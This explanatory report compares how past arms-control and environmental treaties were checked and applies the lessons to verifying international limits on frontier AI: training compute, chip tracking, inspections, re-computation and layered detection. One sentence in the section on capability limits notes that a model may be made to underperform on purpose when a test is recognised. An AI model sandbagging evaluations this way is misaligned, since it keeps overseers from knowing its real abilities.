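| What it limits | Germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Chemical weapons and the chemicals that go into them | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone |
| Who checks | No inspectorate; many members file yearly reports | Inspectors from a treaty organisation in The Hague | IAEA inspectors | Governments report their own figures; scientists measure the air |
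| Who judges a breach | UN Security Council | The members, by vote | The IAEA's board, then the Security Council | A committee of members, then all of them |
| How the limit changes | By consensus at conferences every five years or so | A quick procedure for the lists of chemicals | Each state decides whether to accept stronger inspections | A two-thirds vote can tighten cuts for everyone |
| What happened | A vast secret Soviet programme | Declared stockpiles gone by 2023, but attacks in Syria | Iraq hid a programme until 1991; most of Iran's is now out of sight | About 99% of the chemicals phased out |

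### A ban without inspectors

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax, so an outsider checking compliance has to judge what the anthrax is for. The negotiators created no inspectorate. Many of them thought nobody could verify such a ban, and the US government, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, saw little military use in them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but within two years it was enlarging its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and for more than a decade foreign scientists could not prove them wrong. Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute,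 who defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. Two years later the Harvard scientist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of declarations and visits to check compliance. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that visits would expose biodefence work and company secrets and would still miss a determined violator. No government now claims a right to biological weapons, and the convention may be part of the reason. But governments still have to rely on spies and defectors to learn whether their rivals are keeping the ban.

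### Checking what a state declares

IAEA inspectors treat a nuclear plant much as an auditor treats a warehouse. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the inspectors measure 517 kg, the 3 kg difference comes from theft or measurement error. The IAEA worries about a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a country needs for a first bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The method gets weaker as plants get larger, because a 1% error in measuring 1,000 kg of plutonium is 10 kg, which is more than a bomb's worth.

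Even a perfect count of the nuclear material Iraq declared would have missed its weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with new powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared material. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is optional, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

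The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its inspectors wide powers from the start. Members declare their weapons and certain industrial plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants and watch the weapons being destroyed. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. By then, members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes.

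The convention covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can demand a search of any place in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever requested one. A government that does so may have to hint at how it learned of the site, and if inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish and can expect a challenge in return. The threat of a search may deter some cheating, but that is hard to show. If a search would expose a violation nine times in ten, but members request one in only a tenth of suspicious cases, the chance of detection is 9%. The penalty would then have to be ten times as heavy to deter cheating as well as if members requested a search in every suspicious case.

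### Who says that a member has cheated?

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where five permanent members have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. Russia had little evidence, but any of the five could block even a well-founded complaint against itself.

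Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention found a way around Russia's veto, though slowly. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Attacks with chlorine and sarin continued. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian government forces for several of them, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself name those responsible. In 2021, eight years after Syria joined, they suspended its voting rights, a mild penalty.

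The IAEA's board has 35 members, none with a veto. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the United States also took part in that conflict, that inspectors have had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites since then, and that a second war has hit nuclear facilities since February 2026.

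Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency's inspectors have recently visited only the power plant at Bushehr. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but the agency has never seen it and does not know exactly where it is. The last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, also from June 2025, was 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%. That stock could contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

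Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring under threat of further attack. This may be an excuse, but a government that expects to be bombed does have a reason to keep the location of its equipment secret. Similarly, if rivals in an AI race threatened to sabotage each other's data centres, as in Root's model, each would become more reluctant to admit inspectors.

### A limit that members could tighten

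In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries first agreed only to halve their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, by the late 1990s. Scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet settled its cause. As the evidence against CFCs grew stronger, the members agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

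They could move quickly because countries don't have to ratify tighter cuts on a chemical already listed. Tightening the cuts takes only a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the change binds every member about six months later. In practice the members have settled these adjustments by consensus, although the possibility of a vote presumably makes it harder for one of them to hold out. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists report to the members at least every four years.

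The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and a fund pays developing countries for the cost of switching. Industry also had a reason to accept the protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and expected to sell the substitutes.

Governments report their own production, but atmospheric measurements can reveal production they haven't reported. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. They didn't need access to Chinese factories because the gas had drifted across the border. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers,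 and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Limits between the largest nuclear powers have been disappearing. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, as Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reports. The treaty allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, almost six years before the treaty expired, and never resumed.

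On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no timetable or arms-control talks. Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Such declarations sometimes come before treaties. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same formula in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* says they helped prepare the way for the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which eliminated a class of missiles and cut strategic weapons. But they met again within a year to discuss specific reductions, and even then their talks broke down over American plans for missile defence.

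China is the main obstacle to a three-way nuclear treaty. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000. Equal percentage cuts would preserve that imbalance, and an equal ceiling would require the other two to give up far more. An AI limit set at today's level of capability would raise the same problem, because it would preserve the American lead.

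### Negotiating abroad and at home

A limit that suits both governments can still fail at home. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with a foreign government at one level, while at the other each has to win approval from a legislature, a ruling party or the public. Putnam called the set of agreements that would pass at home a country's win-set. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate would never accept a concession, but if it is too small, no agreement is possible.

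Talks on banning all nuclear tests failed in early 1963 because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Governments could detect explosions in the air from abroad, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year and would accept no more. President Kennedy's government reduced its demand from about 20 to seven but would go no lower, and critics in the Senate said that even seven was too few.

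Public pressure made a narrower ban possible. Open-air nuclear tests were spreading radioactive fallout, and researchers in St Louis were collecting children's milk teeth to measure how much strontium-90 the children had absorbed. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against testing. A treaty banning all but underground tests would address these fears, and it needed no inspectors. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed one in August 1963.

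Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate, and at first mail to Congress was heavily against the treaty. He encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it. By September polls showed about 80% support, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Military leaders had made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests. Once the fallout had gone, most of the public lost interest, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. Public pressure had made more agreements possible, but only on the part of the problem that people could see. This is a warning for AI, where a frightening incident might lead to a ban on that kind of incident without limiting the race to develop it.

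In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. The president may not want one anyway. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced development. After Republican losses in the November midterm elections, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw shifting politics in Washington as a test of the truce with China. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo disagreed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), arguing that Trump's basic approach had not changed. On Putnam's account both could be right, since a president can keep the same intentions but lose the votes he needs to carry them out. In that situation, advice from a citizens' assembly might sway hesitant legislators if it arrived before negotiators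 settled the text.

### Talks, pledges and limits on AI

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a list of red lines, meaning acts or capabilities that are prohibited outright, and to enforce it robustly. Among other things, they suggested banning giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human control.

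In late November 2026, governments were far from that point. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

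The UN has two bodies that could prepare such a framework, though neither can restrict anyone. One is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, and the other is a 40-member scientific panel that published its first thematic brief in September. AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026) compares the scientific panel to the UN's climate panel. It also partly resembles the Montreal Protocol's expert panels, but those advise governments that have already agreed to a limit and can vote to tighten it.

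#### An agency without its main subjects

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", with 22 endorsements. They want mandatory testing before release, evaluations by independent experts and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr wanted middle powers to bring clear red lines to the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

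The call contains no thresholds and is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Its sponsors have not settled where the institution would sit. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers something like the IAEA inside the UN but does not want that to deter anyone, while Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, points to the smaller G7 and G20, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*. The call does not include a demand for slower research, so an agency founded on it could find that a model had crossed a threshold but have no rule to apply.

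#### What companies have promised

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, goes further in one respect by calling on developers to coordinate how fast they improve their models. He proposes three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to their systems. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps depend on rivals, and nobody has yet accepted a shared pace.

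Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. In October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that voluntary commitments were not enough. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of security incidents. They also want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first. That rule is specific enough for an inspector to check, unlike most of the governments' proposals.

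#### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their published texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel. If an experimental Chinese model broke into an American hospital's computers and Chinese engineers shut it down within an hour, Beijing could keep quiet without breaking any promise.

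Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the US-China dialogue on superintelligence must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful because countries that test models in the same way could later agree on which results are dangerous.

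Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Global Times reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but that remark was not specifically about weapons.

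Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single truck as a target. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, since an officer who approves 100 targets in a minute is involved in some sense. Outsiders could hardly check compliance with either version. If the report is accurate, both leaders want to be seen to accept the principle, but the understanding gives neither much reason to rely on the other.

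The US and China continued to compete that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. The table sorts these measures by what they commit the parties to do.

| | Examples in late November 2026 | What a party risks by walking away |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The UN's Global Dialogue; the US-China dialogue and incident channel | Little beyond disappointment |
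| Voluntary pledges | The White House accord; promises to admit embedded evaluators; the reported understanding on military decisions | Criticism and some loss of trust |
| Binding rules in one jurisdiction | The European Union's AI Act | Fines and other legal penalties |
| Binding limits between the main rivals | None on developing advanced AI | Not applicable |

One binding treaty on AI exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024. But governments need not apply it to national security, and it sets no limit on what developers may build.

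### Which features carry over to AI?

The Montreal Protocol's method of changing its limits would suit AI well. New models appear every few months, so a treaty that needed ratification for each new limit would soon be out of date. Governments could ratify the general obligation once and let members adjust the details, such as the training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) above which a project needs approval. The US Senate might resist giving up that control, though it accepted the same arrangement for CFCs. Members should also be able to loosen a limit, in case later evidence about AI is reassuring.

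The protocol's payments and trade rules could also be adapted to AI. Restricting market access, as LaForge and Orr propose, resembles the protocol's ban on trade with countries that hadn't joined. At the Barbados summit, participants asked for regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. If access to these pools depended on complying with the limit, they could serve the same purpose as the ozone fund. But while DuPont could sell another gas for the same refrigerators, a company that gives up the most capable AI has no equally profitable replacement. Secret training runs are also harder to detect, because they release nothing that a foreign weather station could measure.

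Negotiators could copy the chemical treaty's routine inspections of private companies. Chemical manufacturers helped to work out how inspectors could visit a plant without learning its trade secrets, and AI developers would want similar protection. The treaty's challenge inspections, which one government must request against another, have never been used. This suggests that searches of undeclared sites should not depend on one government accusing another. A new treaty could instead select some sites by lottery every year and require a visit whenever certain warning signs appeared. A majority of members should then decide whether there was a breach, with no veto for the accused government. The United States and China may refuse to join on those terms. The agreement could then let each suspend its own obligations if an independent panel found against the other.

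The Soviet biological programme shows how much may depend on insiders. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. It asked for a safe way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. A treaty could require governments to protect people who raise such concerns. This protection would help less in China than in the United States, so a limit that relied on it would be unequal in practice.

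Nuclear safeguards are the most popular template for limits on AI, and they fit one part of it, advanced chips. Like enriched uranium, these chips are scarce and hard to make, so inspectors could count them. Trained AI models would be harder to inspect. When inspectors watched the last American chemical weapons being destroyed, they could be sure that those weapons no longer existed. But an AI model is a file, and a developer that deletes a forbidden one in front of inspectors may have a copy elsewhere. A limit on AI would therefore be easier to check before training has finished than afterwards.

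## How could one country check another's AI development?

Inspectors can check a limit only if it refers to something they can observe. Governments could limit the computing that goes into a model, what the finished model can do, what people use it for, or how quickly models improve. A limit on computing is the easiest to check, and the amount of computing is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

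### What to measure

Training compute is the easiest thing to check because it depends on hardware. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, how fast they work and how long they ran can multiply the three figures to estimate the total number of calculations. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training, so 10,000 of them running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations.

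In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger, because nobody can yet say precisely which AI development is dangerous. They expect this measure to become less reliable, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations, and much of the danger may come from what developers do with a model after its main training.

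A limit on capabilities is closer to what people fear. Inspectors could test whether a model can break into a simulated computer network, for example, and the agreement could forbid the release of any model that can. But inspectors have to be sure they are testing the model the developer actually uses, and a developer that recognises the test may deliberately make the model do badly. A test can also miss an ability that users later discover. Each government would also need an institution to run the tests. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the US nor the Chinese government has one with clear authority over the most advanced models.

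For a service that runs in large data centres, inspectors could check a limit on uses by looking at the requests the model receives and the answers it gives. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) sees much less prospect of verifying detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, where the obstacles are political as well as technical. A limit on uses also leaves the dangerous ability in place for anyone willing to break the rule.

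The pace of development, which Amodei wants companies to coordinate, is the hardest to measure. Inspectors could test each developer's best model every few months, but they would discover a jump in capability only after it had happened. A cap on the yearly growth of training compute would take effect before a jump, but it would not limit progress that comes from better methods. Governments would have to restrict research to slow that kind of progress.

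*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether such restrictions are being followed, from reviews of training code to tests for unexplained gains in ability. It cites a finding that about half of the innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

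An agreement can combine these measures. Inspectors could decide which models to test based on the amount of compute used in training. They could test at regular intervals during a large training run, for instance, and use the results to decide whether training may continue.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into four tasks. The inspector must confirm that a developer's declarations are true, that the declared work complies with the rules, that known data centres do no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden. The table compares the main methods.

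| Method | What it can detect | What the inspector learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and tracking | Chips missing from their declared places | Who owns the chips and where they are | A registry is possible within a year |
| Data-centre inspection | Missing, extra or altered equipment | The size and layout of the site | Usable now |
| Monitoring built into chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Potentially everything a chip does | Needs years of research |
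| Devices attached to chips | Undeclared work at a known site | Power use or samples of data traffic | Designs and small pilots |
| Partial re-computation | False training records | Ideally only whether the records are true | Small pilots; no shared secure data centre yet |
| Interviews and intelligence | Any breach, including a hidden site | Whatever people or intercepted messages reveal | Usable now, with unknown reliability |

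Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre.

Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

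Satellites can help find large data centres. One with about 10,000 H100s uses around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which cap the total calculations in a training run, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The next table converts these caps into chips and time, using the rough speed given above.

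| Ceiling on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Time for a hidden site with 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 290 | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | About 2,900 | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | About 290,000 | 8 years |

Inspectors could be fairly confident that a country was keeping to the highest ceiling even if they missed a site of that size. But that ceiling allows training runs a thousand times larger than the lowest one does. If models become dangerous at 10²⁵ operations, a reliable check at 10²⁷ is of little use.

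Some tracking methods are close to use because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking its chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes one in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds suggests that the chip is less than 500 km from the server. The inspector learns roughly where the chip is but not what it is doing.

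Researchers have built a basic location check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. The method can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and someone who controls the network or a server may be able to distort the result.

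Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within a day or two. If 1% of a large stock had disappeared, 300 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Rival countries would have to use a neutral site, since China would be very unlikely to deliver its chips to a US embassy.

### Why physical access helps

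A chip can report its own location or activity, but a government that has tampered with the chip can falsify the report. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating government may be willing to spend billions of dollars. They doubt that current chips could protect their secret keys against it, and they think more secure chips are at least two years away. Inspectors who can enter the building can already count the chips, check a random sample and install cameras to make sure that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive.

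Physical access can also help inspectors control how a data centre uses its chips. During training, large groups of chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each set of updates takes about two trillion bytes, compared with about 3,000 for a page of text. Inspectors could therefore divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow only slow connections between the groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment and watch them on camera, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods for an agreement that has to start soon. However, it would block some legitimate work, such as generating video, and would be less effective against training methods that need less communication.

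As a last resort, inspectors can have the power switched off and confirm that it stays off. This is expensive for the owner but requires no new technology.

Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies with real-looking labels to replace servers that had already gone. Inspectors should therefore check that machines work, as well as reading their serial numbers.

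The main difficulty with access is political. Governments may regard AI data centres as military secrets and will care who the inspectors are. Uppsala University (2026) found that past treaties most often had the parties inspect each other, while some created a new organisation or used an existing one. The host country would presumably insist on escorting the inspectors, as in nuclear inspections.

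### Checking what the chips do

Even after finding every chip, an inspector wouldn't know whether any were training a forbidden model. Chips with suitable security features could keep signed records of the code and data they use, which would be the most direct evidence of what they were doing. But both sides would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. If existing chips proved insecure, owners might have to replace them, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

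Separate devices would avoid some of this expense. A meter can record how much power the chips draw, and a network tap can copy a sample of the data passing between them. If a developer says its chips were answering simple questions but they drew as much power as a training run would, the inspector has a reason to investigate. Both governments could examine the design of these devices, which are much simpler than an AI chip. Power readings reveal little about a model but have a wide margin of error, while network taps are more precise and more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that would sit beside an existing chip in a tamper-proof case. They estimate that one version would take one to two years to develop and about another year to make and install widely.

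*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of all data going in or out. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself. The inspector receives only the hashes, and can later select some and require the developer to submit the original data to a secure facility. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

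Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device is only a design so far. It would make smuggling out the results of secret work hard, but it would not directly prevent the work.

#### Repeating part of the training

An inspector can use partial re-computation to check a developer's training records. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the code and data used in between. The inspector picks some intervals at random and repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each. The result should closely match the next saved copy. Small differences are normal because the same calculation can give slightly different results when many chips share the work.

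Suppose the records cover 1,000 intervals and 50 of them are false. An inspector who repeats 60 intervals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, while using only 6% of the original computing. A clever forger might produce records that pass this test, so researchers are also working on ways to recognise forged data and code.

A developer's records can be accurate but incomplete, so the inspector also has to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the developer can account for 6.9 million, the other 300,000 would allow about 4.3 × 10²³ calculations. That is below the lowest ceiling in the table, but the total for three such months would exceed it, so inspectors would need to add up the unexplained hours over time rather than assess each month separately.

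Re-computation requires the developer to hand over its code and its model, which are among its most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is to run it in a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply and secure the machines, so that it can trust the results. The developer's side would control everything that leaves the building, so that the inspector receives only the agreed result.

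Tests of these ideas began only recently. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which uses network taps and re-computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. A system that works on one rack may not work on 100,000 chips, but tests where someone tries to cheat are more informative than further designs.

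*Verification for International AI Governance* estimated in 2025 that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Spending has been modest. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure devices attached to chips, enough to buy about 137 H100s at the price they use. They expected a funding round announced in 2025 to provide another $2 million to $10 million for related work.

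### Interviews and intelligence

People can reveal a breach that machines miss. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people worked on a secret project and each independently had a 1% chance of giving it away in an interview, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95%. With 20 people, it falls to about 18%. A government would choose those 20 carefully and watch them closely, so the real figure might be lower. As AI systems take over more research, a secret project may need fewer people.

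Interviewers could limit the loss of secrets by asking only questions that both sides had already approved. Scher also favors sponsoring research on better lie detection, since even a weak signal might justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues advise against developing it because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems right, since a reliable lie detector would be at least as useful for finding dissidents as for finding secret training runs.

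Intelligence agencies can check another country without its permission, by recruiting informants, intercepting messages or following payments for chips. They can look for every kind of breach, including hidden data centres. But they may not be able to show their evidence to anyone else, and most countries have much weaker agencies than the United States and China. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on these two to watch each other. That would fail if the two agreed to overlook each other's breaches.

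### What happens when checks overlap?

Since no single check is reliable, Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle be used to look for every kind of breach. Several moderately good checks can be much better than one. For example, if power sensors have a 50% chance of detecting a certain breach, re-computation 40% and staff interviews 30%, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, so the chance that at least one detects it is 79%.

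Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose inspectors use the same chip registry to decide where to put the sensors, which records to test and whom to interview. In 20% of cases, the cheating country uses chips that never entered the registry, and all three checks fail. To keep their overall rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, the checks must succeed in 62.5%, 50% and 37.5% of the remaining cases. If they are independent in those cases, combined detection is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375 × 0.5 × 0.625), or about 71%. If the two weaker checks caught only breaches that the sensors also caught, they would add nothing, and combined detection would be 50%.

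A second check that fails for different reasons may be more useful than a better version of the first. For example, a second brand of power meter would have most of the first one's weaknesses, but an interview would have few of them. Checks can also strengthen one another. A government needs engineers to tamper with sensors, and one of those engineers may reveal the tampering.

A government that wants to cheat can also choose where to do it. If inspectors have a 79% chance of detecting a breach at a declared data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one, a government able to build a hidden site can cheat there and face only a 30% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system mainly by the weakest of its four tasks. In the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, where cheating brought a gain of 1, a penalty of 1.3 would be enough to deter cheating at declared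 sites, but the penalty would have to be more than 3.3 to deter it at hidden ones. Adding a fourth check at declared sites would not reduce the penalty needed for hidden ones.

### Efficiency, released models and secrets

Some critics doubt that limits based on hardware can last, because developers need less and less hardware to build the same model. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year. After five years it would take about 3,100, too few for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first as the requirement falls. Known chips would remain easier to monitor, because inspectors track each one.

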